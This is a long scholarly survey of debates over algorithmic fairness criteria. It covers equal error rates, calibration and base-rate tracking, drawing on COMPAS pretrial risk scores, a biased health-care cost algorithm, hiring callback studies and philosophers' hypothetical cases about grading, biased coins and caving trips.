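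If no one deserves detention for a future crime, people who would be rearrested have the same claim to freedom as people who would not, and there is no reason to separate them by Y. Long finds it quite plausible that detaining true positives also violates their rights, and sets the idea aside only because it would make the court's problem trivial, since the court should then never detain anyone. If courts detain people anyway, and all defendants have equal claims, the natural comparison is between the shares of each group in jail rather than between error rates. In the earlier detention example, those shares are 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

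One reply is that desert can rest on what a person is like now. A man who has resolved to attack a witness already has that intention at the hearing. On this view, desert depends on the disposition, and a later arrest is only evidence of it. Suppose that in the detention example everyone with a risk of 0.8 has a dangerous disposition and no one with a risk of 0.2 does. The court then detains exactly the dangerous people, so both error rates, measured against disposition, are zero in both groups. The false positives behind the rates of 20% and 5.9% are dangerous people who would not have been rearrested.

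But risk scores measure little that resembles a settled intention. According to Long, COMPAS probably uses age, sex, juvenile and adult criminal record, and the current charge. Young men are arrested more often than older women, but people are not responsible for their age or sex. A court that treats a high score as a basis for what defendants deserve therefore holds them responsible partly for things they did not choose.

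Another reply appeals to liability instead of desert. In the ethics of self-defence, a person is liable to a harm if inflicting it to stop a threat would not wrong them, whether or not they deserve to suffer. A driver who skipped a brake check and now cannot stop may be liable to injury if injuring them is the only way to save a pedestrian, but few people would say that the driver deserves it. Y matters again on this view because detaining someone who would have harmed nobody protects nobody, so people with Y = 0 have a complaint that people with Y = 1 lack. The analogy is imperfect because the car is already out of control, while a defendant who might commit a crime can still decide not to. Quarantine may be a closer parallel, and most people would think that the state owes a blameless carrier decent conditions and perhaps compensation.

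The timing problem mostly disappears if the treatment is help, because a claim based on need can depend on the future. Mayson (2018), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that officials should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible, and that risk assessment could be valuable in a system that did so. Offering help would also change who has a grievance. If Broward County had used COMPAS scores to offer housing or work, the people it failed would have been those with low scores who were later arrested. Among defendants with a new arrest, 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants had low scores, so the same error rates would have favoured Black defendants.

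### Arrests, costs and other imperfect records

Even if later conduct is what matters, the records may not show it. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term "label bias" for systematic errors in outcome data. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data show whom the police arrested. One study they cite found that concentrating police in certain areas of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even when the amount of speeding did not.

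Police choose where to look for drug and traffic offences, so studies of these offences are weaker evidence about robbery or assault, which victims often report. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) distinguishes two possible sources of racial disparity in crime data: unequal law enforcement and unequal rates of offending. Arrest records alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

A small example shows what this does to error rates. Take two groups of 100 defendants, in each of which 40 people will commit a crime and 60 will not. The police catch all 40 offenders in the heavily policed group but only 20 in the lightly policed group. A risk tool then produces these results:

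| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders whom police catch | 32 of 40 flagged | 16 of 20 flagged |
| Offenders whom police miss | None | 10 of 20 flagged |
| People who do not offend | 12 of 60 flagged | 6 of 60 flagged |
| False-positive rate, by arrests | 20% | 20% (16 of 80) |
| False-positive rate, by offending | 20% | 10% (6 of 60) |
| False-negative rate, by arrests | 20% | 20% (4 of 20) |
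| False-negative rate, by offending | 20% | 35% (14 of 40) |

A harmless person is twice as likely to be flagged in the heavily policed group, but an auditor who relied on arrests would conclude that the tool satisfies equalized odds. The auditor cannot correct this mistake from the arrest data, which show only that the tool flagged 16 of the 80 people in the lightly policed group who had no new arrest. The true false-positive rate in that group could be anywhere from 0%, if all 16 were offenders whom the police missed, to 27%, if all 16 were harmless.

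Biased labels can also make a tool look unfair when it isn't. Suppose the tool flags 32 of the 40 offenders and 12 of the 60 harmless people in each group. In the lightly policed group, half of the offenders escape arrest, including 16 who were flagged and now count as false positives. The measured false-positive rate there is 35% (28 of 80), compared with 20% (12 of 60) in the other group, so the audit would show a bias against the lightly policed group.

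The COMPAS figures may contain this kind of error. If the police watch Black defendants more closely than white defendants, more of the white defendants counted as false positives may have reoffended without being arrested. The true gap in false-positive rates could therefore be wider than the 21 percentage points in ProPublica's data, though nobody knows by how much.

Long treats the same flaw as a failure of calibration. If the police arrest one group more readily, a score that is accurate about rearrest exaggerates that group's risk of committing a crime, and judges who read it as a risk of crime will be too harsh on that group. Long thinks the scores should be corrected. Equalizing false-positive rates would move decisions based on COMPAS scores in the right direction, but only because the group with the higher rearrest rate is also the disadvantaged one.

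Gathering more data can make label bias worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes lead to the same number of arrests there. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes neighbourhood will predict arrests better and crimes worse. They advise leaving out any fact that, after accounting for the other facts in the model, correlates with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

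They illustrate the problem with data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. No one has a record of everybody's crimes, so they had to simulate the true outcomes under different assumptions. The simulations show how the choice of model depends on those assumptions, but not which assumptions are correct. They also qualify Hardt and colleagues' hope that equalized odds would encourage firms to collect better information, because when the label is biased, the extra information may improve only the measured error rates.

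In a rare case from health care, researchers could compare a label with something closer to the truth. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care (Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full paper in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for data science students). The study covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It did not use race, and it predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for need.

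The score predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination.

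Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but changing what the model predicted had a smaller effect. When Obermeyer's team trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while a model has to predict them from the previous year's insurance claims.

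Patients' claims to this programme rest on need, so the relevant comparison is between equally ill people. An auditor who compared people whose care cost the same would have found almost nothing wrong. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses. But laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

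### Outcomes that the decision changes or hides

Obermeyer and colleagues also had to check that the programme had not greatly changed patients' health in the year they measured it. If it had, the extra care would have made the selected patients look healthier, and their health would have been a poor test of the score.

Detention affects the outcome more directly, since it keeps people off the streets. Long calls this a considerable complication that muddies the idea of a "correct" decision, but leaves it aside for simplicity. The usual way to handle it is to give each person two outcomes. Let Y(release) be 1 if the person would be rearrested after release, and Y(detain) be 1 if the person would be rearrested despite detention. The court observes only the outcome that follows its actual decision. The false-positive rate that matters to defendants is

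P(D = 1 ∣ Y(release) = 0, A = a),

which is the chance of jail for people in group a who would not be rearrested if they were free. The rates of 20% and 5.9% in the detention example are of this kind, because the example stipulates what the detained people would have done.

A real auditor has only the records. Suppose no one in jail is rearrested. The records for group A then show ten people with a new arrest, all of whom the court had released, and 90 people without one, 50 of whom were in jail. The recorded false-positive rate is 50 of 90, or 56%, in group A and 20 of 84, or 24%, in group B. The recorded false-negative rate is 100% in both groups, because only released people could be rearrested.

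If the auditor instead assumes nothing about what the detained people would have done, the true false-positive rate could be anything from 0% to 56% in A and from 0% to 24% in B. These ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell from the data which group has the higher rate. The auditor can narrow the ranges by assuming that detained and released people with the same recorded features would behave alike. That assumption fails if judges respond to something that isn't in the file, such as a threat a defendant makes in court. The court could get a better answer by releasing a random sample of the people it would normally detain, but some of them might commit crimes. Lenders can run this kind of experiment more easily, by making a few loans they would otherwise refuse and accepting the losses.

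It is also doubtful that what a person deserves can depend on what they would have done if released. That can vary with the kind of release. A defendant who would be rearrested if simply let go might stay out of trouble if the court also found him somewhere to live, so whether he is a false positive depends on which alternative to jail the court should have considered. And if human behaviour is partly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about what a jailed person would have done, only a probability. A court could still calculate an average false-positive rate from these probabilities, but it could not divide the people in jail into those who deserved release and those who did not. These problems are a reason to compare people by the risk they presented at the hearing.

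### Past decisions used as outcomes

Many organisations have little data beyond records of their own decisions. If a firm trains a hiring model on its interviewers' decisions about past applicants, the model learns to imitate the interviewers. An audit that treats those decisions as the true outcome cannot reveal any prejudice in them, as with the caseworkers' labels in Amsterdam.

In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, the statisticians Ping Zhang, Naiwen Ying and Wang Miao try to recover the deserved decisions from the biased ones. Y is the recorded decision, such as whether an employer called an applicant back, and Y* is the desert decision, free of any unfairness. They measure discrimination by P(Y = 0 ∣ Y* = 1), the share of deserving people denied the benefit, and preferential treatment by P(Y = 1 ∣ Y* = 0), the share of undeserving people who get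 it. Both are error rates of the past decision-maker, with the desert decision treated as the true outcome.

Since no one observes Y*, the method requires three assumptions:

- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, whether someone deserves the benefit does not depend on group.
- Unfairness runs in one direction. No undeserving member of the disadvantaged group gets the benefit, and no deserving member of the advantaged group is refused it.
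- Some recorded fact helps to predict who is deserving but does not affect how unfairly the decision-maker treats people who are otherwise alike.

Suppose the recorded fact is the quality of a résumé. Employers call back 30% of Black applicants with high-quality résumés and 12% of those with low-quality ones. For white applicants, the rates are 55% and 28%. Let h and l be the shares of high-quality and low-quality applicants who deserve a callback. Employers turn away the same proportion of deserving Black applicants at each level of quality, so

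h / l = 30 / 12 = 2.5.

White applicants go without a callback only if they don't deserve one, and at each level employers favour the same proportion of the undeserving. The shares without a callback, 45% and 72%, therefore give

(1 − h) / (1 − l) = 45 / 72 = 0.625.

Solving the two equations gives h = 50% and l = 20%. Employers called back 30% of the high-quality group when 50% deserved it, so they must have turned away 40% of the deserving Black applicants. They also called back 10% of the undeserving white applicants.

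Zhang and colleagues apply the method to a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés randomly assigned Black- or white-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones. Using résumé quality as the auxiliary fact, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of all decisions differed from what the applicant deserved, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 2.4%. Most of the unfairness was discrimination against Black-named applicants. Employers denied deserved callbacks at an estimated rate near zero for most applicants, but around 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200, almost all of whom applied for sales representative jobs.

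The 1.6% figure adds little to the original experiment. Each type of name appeared on a random half of the résumés, so the first two assumptions imply that the share of undeserved decisions is half the 3.2-percentage-point gap in callback rates, or 1.6%. The full model does add the division between discrimination and favouritism, and the finding about sales jobs.

That division depends on the third assumption, which Zhang and colleagues defend by pointing out that employers never saw the researchers' quality ratings. But employers did see the experience, honours and skills behind the ratings, and might have valued them differently under a Black-sounding name. The analysis adjusts for many of these features, but employers could also see any that it misses.

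The second assumption is strong, because if employers never turn away a deserving white applicant, none of the roughly 90% of white-named applicants who heard nothing deserved a callback. The model finds little favouritism towards white applicants, so it in effect defines a deserved callback as whatever employers give to people with white-sounding names. If employers care about something irrelevant to the job, the model will count that as part of desert. The results are also sensitive to larger violations of the assumptions. In simulations where employers made each supposedly impossible mistake 10% of the time, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share of undeserved decisions in only about 84% or 85% of runs.

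If the estimates are roughly right, adding a fairness criterion to a model trained on the wrong label is a poor substitute for correcting the label. An ordinary model trained on the recorded callbacks rejects 65% of the Black-named applicants whom the desert rule would select, and a model constrained to remove the average causal effect of race still rejects 51%.

The best rule in this framework scores applicants by the probability that they deserve the benefit, given their relevant characteristics. Zhang and colleagues prove that this score is calibrated to the desert decision, and say that the rule avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But the rule need not equalize error rates. If the risks in the detention example were applicants' chances of being deserving, a firm that accepted everyone with a chance of at least 50% would reject 20% of the deserving applicants in A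 and 50% of those in B.

This is the infra-marginality problem again, but now the outcome is desert itself, so biased policing or bad records cannot explain the gap. Deserving people in B have a lower chance of getting what they deserve, even though the firm uses its information as well as possible and applies one standard to everyone. Correcting the label removes some reasons for ignoring unequal error rates, but it does not settle whether such a gap is unfair.

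### Qualifications with unjust causes

An outcome can be accurately recorded and still be the result of an injustice. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) examines this problem, and an earlier summary of the argument appears in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020). If merit is unjustly distributed, a procedure that identifies it accurately will reproduce the injustice, and may do so more faithfully than a random procedure would. Equal error rates don't prevent this, because a perfect classifier has an error rate of zero for every group and still reproduces the injustice.

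In a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out, for example, that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans. A bank could satisfy the statistical definition of equal opportunity without helping disabled people who would have repaid if they had been able to find work.

Philosophers disagree about whether this changes what people deserve. In the earlier example, the firm accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in each group, and 20 applicants from B are qualified. Suppose 50 would have been qualified if B's schools had been as good as A's. Then 30 applicants are unqualified only because of bad schools.

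On one view, the 30 applicants still don't deserve the job. A good paper deserves a high grade even if the student owes some of her ability to a fortunate upbringing. If people also had to deserve whatever makes them deserving, they would have to deserve the causes of that too, and so on without end, so nobody would deserve anything. The applicants have a serious complaint, but it is against whoever ran the schools, and they deserve training or compensation. The firm still gives deserving applicants in both groups an 80% chance.

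On the opposing view, desert depends on what people have made of their opportunities, so an injustice cannot reduce what its victims deserve. If the 30 unqualified applicants in B who would have been qualified without the injustice worked as hard as the qualified applicants in A, they are equally deserving. The firm accepts about six of them, along with 16 of the 20 who are qualified. A deserving applicant in B therefore has a 44% chance of a job (22 of 50), compared with 80% in A, although the recorded error rates are the same. This view is harder to defend for jobs in which competence matters to other people. Patients have good reason to refuse a surgeon who would have been competent if she had gone to a better medical school. The firm also cannot tell which of the 80 unqualified applicants are the 30.

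Counterfactual fairness is a statistical test meant to capture this concern. A prediction passes if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. If the 30 would have gone to better schools as members of A, an accurate prediction that they are unqualified fails the test. Clinton Castro, David O'Brien and Ben Schwan discuss the test in the abstracts of the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, where they describe "fairness" as a placeholder for various egalitarian concerns. This variety helps explain why both views have some appeal. The firm respects formal equality of opportunity if it chooses applicants on their qualifications, but substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have had a fair chance to become qualified.

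Even if the 30 don't deserve the job, the firm may have another reason not to hold their lack of qualifications against them. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, defends the worry that data-based decisions compound earlier wrongs, and may do so on a larger scale than before. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives the example of women who take more parental leave because of unjust pressure to care for children. An employer who prefers men because they take less leave uses the effect of that injustice as a reason to disadvantage these women further.

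Lippert-Rasmussen is sceptical of a special duty not to compound injustice, and contrasts it with a duty not to worsen the position of people who are already unjustly badly off. The two duties usually forbid the same decisions, but not always. If the firm rejects one of the 30 for being rude at the interview, and her rudeness has nothing to do with her schooling, it leaves her worse off than if it had hired her but doesn't compound the injustice.

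Eidelson also doubts that compounding an injustice wrongs the individual, and is more concerned about the combined effect of many such decisions. If most employers select people in this way, members of B will continue to have worse jobs and lower status, and their children may go to the same bad schools. That is a reason to change how employers select people, or to improve the schools, even if every applicant gets what he or she deserves.

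## Hypothetical cases used against equal error rates

Philosophers often test a fairness criterion by describing a procedure that seems fair and checking whether it meets the criterion. If it doesn't, fairness can't always require that criterion. The best-known cases against equal error rates involve grading papers and flipping coins. They leave out the biased records and unknown outcomes that complicate the debate about COMPAS.

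### Grading papers

Long uses grading to argue that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair, although grading nearly meets the conditions under which equalized odds expresses equal treatment.

In the example, a course has two discussion sections of 30 students each, and every paper truly deserves either an A or a B. The teacher makes mistakes, but 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. (Long gives the figures for the Bs, and the others follow from the totals.)

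| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 18 get an A, 2 get a B | 6 get an A, 4 get a B |
| Papers that deserve a B | 2 get an A, 8 get a B | 4 get an A, 16 get a B |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |
| Share of Bs that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of As that are correct | 90% | 60% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally deserving student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section. A B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. Long takes this to be the risk Filbert ran, and concludes that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. More generally, Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to another group,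 they have no fairness complaint about it, and that if nobody has such a complaint, the gap is not unfair.

A view about risk lies behind this verdict. Like Corbett-Davies and Goel, Long bases the threshold on how much each kind of mistake matters. In the simplest version, where TP, FP, TN and FN are the values of the four possible results, detention is the better choice when the probability of rearrest is above

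(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

If correct decisions have a value of 0, a wrongful detention −3 and a wrongful release −1, the threshold for detention is a 3/4 chance of rearrest. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. A court that detained everyone with an 8 would in effect treat the wrongful detention of Black defendants as less serious than that of white defendants, which is unfair. Long does not think unequal error rates have a similar implication. Long accepts that a higher threshold for Black defendants may be right if detention does them more harm, but because of the extra harm, not the base rates.

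However, the 20% figure is the chance that someone who got a B deserved an A, but Filbert's complaint is about the chance that someone who deserved an A would get a B. That chance was 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2. Whether he has reason to prefer section 1 depends on what would have been different there. If the teacher responds only to the paper, Filbert would have got the same B for the same paper. But if the teacher expects weak work from section 2, he might have got an A in section 1.

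Unless the gap in error rates is due to chance, either the A papers in section 2 are harder to recognise or the teacher treats the sections differently. The numbers are compatible with either explanation. A teacher who was equally likely to misgrade every A paper would, on average, have the same error rate in both sections. Long assumes that the grading procedure is the same in both, and if so, the reply to Filbert is right. Patty and Penn's envy-free condition gives the opposite answer because it holds fixed only how a person behaves when comparing groups, while Long also holds fixed the evidence the decision-maker sees.

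The grades in Long's example are also not equally reliable. Someone who relied on the As would be wrong 10% of the time about section 1 and 40% of the time about section 2. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari adapt the case so that both grades are correct two-thirds of the time in each group:

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 2 get an A, 100 get a B | 200 get an A, 1 gets a B |
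| Papers that deserve a B | 1 gets an A, 200 get a B | 100 get an A, 2 get a B |

A Buddhist student who deserves an A has a 2% chance of getting one, compared with 99.5% for a Muslim student who deserves one. A teacher who gave every Buddhist a B and every Muslim an A without reading the papers would grade 201 correctly in each group, and the teacher in this case grades 202 correctly. Grading can therefore be equally reliable for both groups and still be almost the same as grading by religion.

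Long could object that the teacher is too inaccurate, since Long allows complaints about avoidable risk. But the teacher makes 101 mistakes in each group, so inaccuracy alone doesn't explain why the Buddhist students in particular, who received 100 of the 101 undeserved Bs, seem to have a grievance.

Long also argues that equal error rates have implausible consequences. In the original case, the teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1. In another case, a government gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. To equalize false-positive rates, it would have to set a higher risk threshold for Black defendants than for white ones, so fewer Black defendants would get the money. Equalizing false-negative rates would also favour white defendants, because COMPAS misses a larger share of the white defendants who are rearrested. Long's objection is strong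 if a person's claim to the cash depends on their risk, but weaker if it depends on whether they would in fact be rearrested.

Finally, Long explains why equal error rates seem attractive. Suppose 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but there are only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of them the same 20% chance of exclusion (Long mistakenly writes 25%). When the organisers don't know who is short enough, they can't hold this lottery, and Long concludes that it makes no sense to ask them to equalize the odds. Uncertainty does make equal odds harder to achieve, and achieving them may mean more mistakes, but it doesn't follow that people who are short enough lose their equal claim to go.

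### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden describes people who each receive a biased coin at random and then go at random to room A or room B. Every coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict how each person's coin will land. The predictor uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

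| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 coins at 0.75: 9 heads, 3 tails | 10 coins at 0.6: 6 heads, 4 tails |
| Predicted tails | 8 coins at 0.125: 1 head, 7 tails | 10 coins at 0.4: 4 heads, 6 tails |
| False-positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False-negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Average score if heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score if tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

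Both rooms have a base rate of 10 in 20, so unequal base rates can't be the cause of the gaps. The coins in room A are easier to predict because their chances of landing heads are further from 0.5, which is another example of infra-marginality. The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the best information available. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, although it violates every one of the eleven statistical criteria under discussion except calibration within groups.

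It follows that a prediction can be fair without equal error rates or predictive parity. Hedden also infers that a gap is not even a small unfairness outweighed by other considerations, because a perfectly fair predictor has no unfairness at all. But the case doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, or that equal error rates are never required.

The example depends heavily on the random assignment. Across both rooms, 7 of the 20 people whose coins land tails are false positives. Before anyone entered a room, each room was equally likely to be the one with more errors, so the assignment favored none of the 20. Race, by contrast, affects people's circumstances from birth. A random split of these 40 people would separate the coins this completely only about once in 70 billion attempts, so anyone who came across such rooms would suspect that someone had sorted the coins. A counterexample only has to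 be possible, but error gaps usually arise in very different ways.

**Predictions and decisions.** One objection is that a prediction with no consequences can't be unfair to anyone. According to Hedden, this concedes that the predictions themselves aren't unfair, and some beliefs may wrong people even if nobody acts on them. Hedden also suggests a version in which everyone predicted to be a heads person has to pay $10. Those whose coins landed tails would lose an average of $3 in room A and $4 in room B. Hedden would still see no unfairness, since nobody pays because of their room.

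That seems right for coins, but nobody deserves to keep $10 because a coin landed tails, so the case has no equally deserving people whom the procedure could treat unequally. Hedden also allows that courts might sometimes be right to apply different risk thresholds to different groups when they act on a fair prediction. Someone could accept everything Hedden says about predictions and still think courts should equalize error rates in their decisions.

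**Socially salient groups.** Rooms have no social importance, so Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's principle of fair equality of chances doesn't apply to them. Hedden acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, are not a basis of historical oppression and don't affect people's characteristics. A variant of the caving trip avoids this objection because its groups are men and women. The organisers use stride length to exclude people who are probably over six feet tall, and a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. In Long's figures, the organisers wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who would fit (50%) and 20 of the 100 women who would fit (20%).

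Men are a socially salient group, yet few people would call this unfair to them, so the case is better evidence than the coins against a general requirement of equal error rates. But missing a caving trip is a small loss, and it doesn't add to any wider disadvantage that men face. A requirement limited to serious harms, or to groups that are already badly off, could be consistent with both cases. In response to this debate, David Gray Grant reinterprets equalized odds instead of giving it up.

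Eleonora Viganò and colleagues object that the coin predictor needs information about only one coin, whereas a machine-learning system predicts what one person will do from what many other people have done. Hertweck (2023), a co-author, explains in *People are not coins* that someone can toss a single coin a thousand times to learn its bias, but there is almost never enough data on a single person to train a model. Viganò and colleagues accept that the coin case is a counterexample, but conclude that equal error rates might still be necessary for most systems in use.

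In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher replies with a modified case in which the coins come from factory runs, every coin in a run has the same bias, and the labels record how earlier coins from that run landed. The predictor now relies on data about other coins, but the error rates don't change and the procedure seems just as fair. Hedden's own argument includes a similar variation, in which real people with calibrated risk scores go to the two rooms at random. These replies largely answer the objection. Using other people's data to judge someone may raise moral problems, but it doesn't explain why error rates in particular would have to be equal.

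### Base-rate tracking

Calibration is not the only criterion that the coin case leaves standing. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

E(S ∣ A = a) − E(S ∣ A = b) = P(Y = 1 ∣ A = a) − P(Y = 1 ∣ A = b).

Under this criterion, a predictor should treat two groups differently only to the extent that the groups differ. The coin predictor passes because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva also connects the criterion to a formal account of what it means for an algorithm to treat an individual fairly.

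According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva considers base-rate tracking at least necessary for fairness and weak calibration insufficient. Weak calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group, but not to equal the actual probability. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in one neighbourhood and 12% in another, whatever their race, and a bank scores everyone in the first 0.1 and everyone in the second 0.9. Each score means the same thing for Black and white applicants. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in the second neighbourhood, their average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, a difference of 48 points, but their default rates differ by only 1.2 points. The scores violate base-rate tracking because they exaggerate the difference in default rates. But a bank that scored by neighbourhood in order to exclude Black applicants would still satisfy base-rate tracking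 if it used the accurate scores of 0.10 and 0.12.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that base-rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates. The reason is much the same as in Kleinberg's proof. If people without the outcome have an average score of x in every group and people with it have an average of y, the average scores of two groups differ by

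(p₁ − p₂) × (y − x).

Base-rate tracking requires this to equal p₁ − p₂. If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone else 0.

Eva also argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness, using an insurer that scores drivers by their credit record alone. The four groups are the same size:

| | Actual risk | Score |
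|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Old drivers have a lower risk than young drivers among those with a score of 5%, but a higher risk among those with a score of 10%. These differences cancel out, so young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, and Eva judges the insurer fair to both.

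Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, finds this unconvincing. An old driver with good credit gains nothing from the insurer's leniency towards old drivers with bad credit. Credit does not predict risk among young drivers, yet those with bad credit get twice the score of the others. The second point is especially strong, because the insurer treats these young drivers worse for no statistical reason.

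Fleisher offers a counterexample to both calibration and base-rate tracking, in which scores violate both but nobody has a reasonable complaint. A city checks houses for lead paint. Missing a case could poison a child and removing the paint is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 corresponds to a higher chance of lead paint for them, and the average scores are equal even though the base rates differ.

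The example doesn't count against equal error rates, since both groups have a false-positive rate of 100% and a false-negative rate of 0%. Fleisher suggests that giving school-attendance cash to every child would refute equal error rates in the same way, but that policy also makes both rates equal across groups. Defenders of calibration could reply that giving every house a 10 expresses a decision to treat them all, not a prediction.

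### When calibration is required

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that fairness only sometimes requires calibration. They understand unfairness as a form of discrimination in which someone treats members of a socially important group worse because they belong to it, and in which such acts generally leave the group worse off.

In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth 1 to someone who enjoys it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and skipping it is worth 0. If a viewer has probability p of enjoying a film, watching it has an expected value of 2p − 1, so it is worth watching if p is above 0.5. The service gives women accurate probabilities but gives men inaccurate ones. If Bob sees a score of 0.6 for a film he has a 30% chance of enjoying, he watches it and can expect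 to lose 0.4. Men generally end up worse off than women, which Loi and Heitz count as discrimination.

They add that equal error rates would not solve the problem. Men's mistakes might involve films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, with an expected loss of 0.8, while women's involved films they had a 40% chance of enjoying, with a loss of 0.2. But here a "false positive" is a film that was not worth the gamble, which differs from the usual meaning, a film that the viewer watched and disliked. On the usual definition, a viewer's average benefit is

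p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR,

where p is now the share of films the viewer would enjoy, TPR is the share of those that the viewer watches, and FPR is the share of the other films that the viewer watches. If men and women would enjoy the same share of films, equal error rates do give them the same average benefit. The case supports calibration more clearly when viewers have different alternatives to watching, because each of them then needs an accurate probability to compare with a different threshold.

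In the second case, a judge uses "high risk" and "low risk" labels to decide who gets parole. The only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend. The judge sets different thresholds for men and women so that both error rates are the same for each sex. "High risk" then means something different for each sex, but men and women who would not reoffend suffer the same average harm, so Loi and Heitz find no discrimination. This result depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend, because, as they note, equal error rates would not generally equalize the average harm across all male and all female prisoners. Equal error rates would therefore be enough to avoid discrimination in this case, provided that a prisoner's claim to release depends on whether they would reoffend.

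### The reference-class objection

Hu objects to the evidential argument for calibration because everyone belongs to many groups, and calibration in one of them doesn't establish what a score means for an individual. This is the reference-class problem, a long-standing difficulty in probability theory. A person's probability of some outcome can depend on how one classifies them.

Suppose an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The following shares of them go on to have the outcome:

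| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people who score 8, the average chance of the outcome is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, since the averages are 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her chance of the outcome is 80% based on her race, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on her race, age and sex together. Adding her job or town might change it again. Calibration by race therefore can't guarantee that her 8 means the same as a Black man's 8.

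Researchers can reduce the problem by requiring calibration in many overlapping groups at once. But no imperfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because one could always define a group as the people it is wrong about. Hu adds that a method for finding the right reference class for each person would make calibration unnecessary, since one could look up the person's probability directly.

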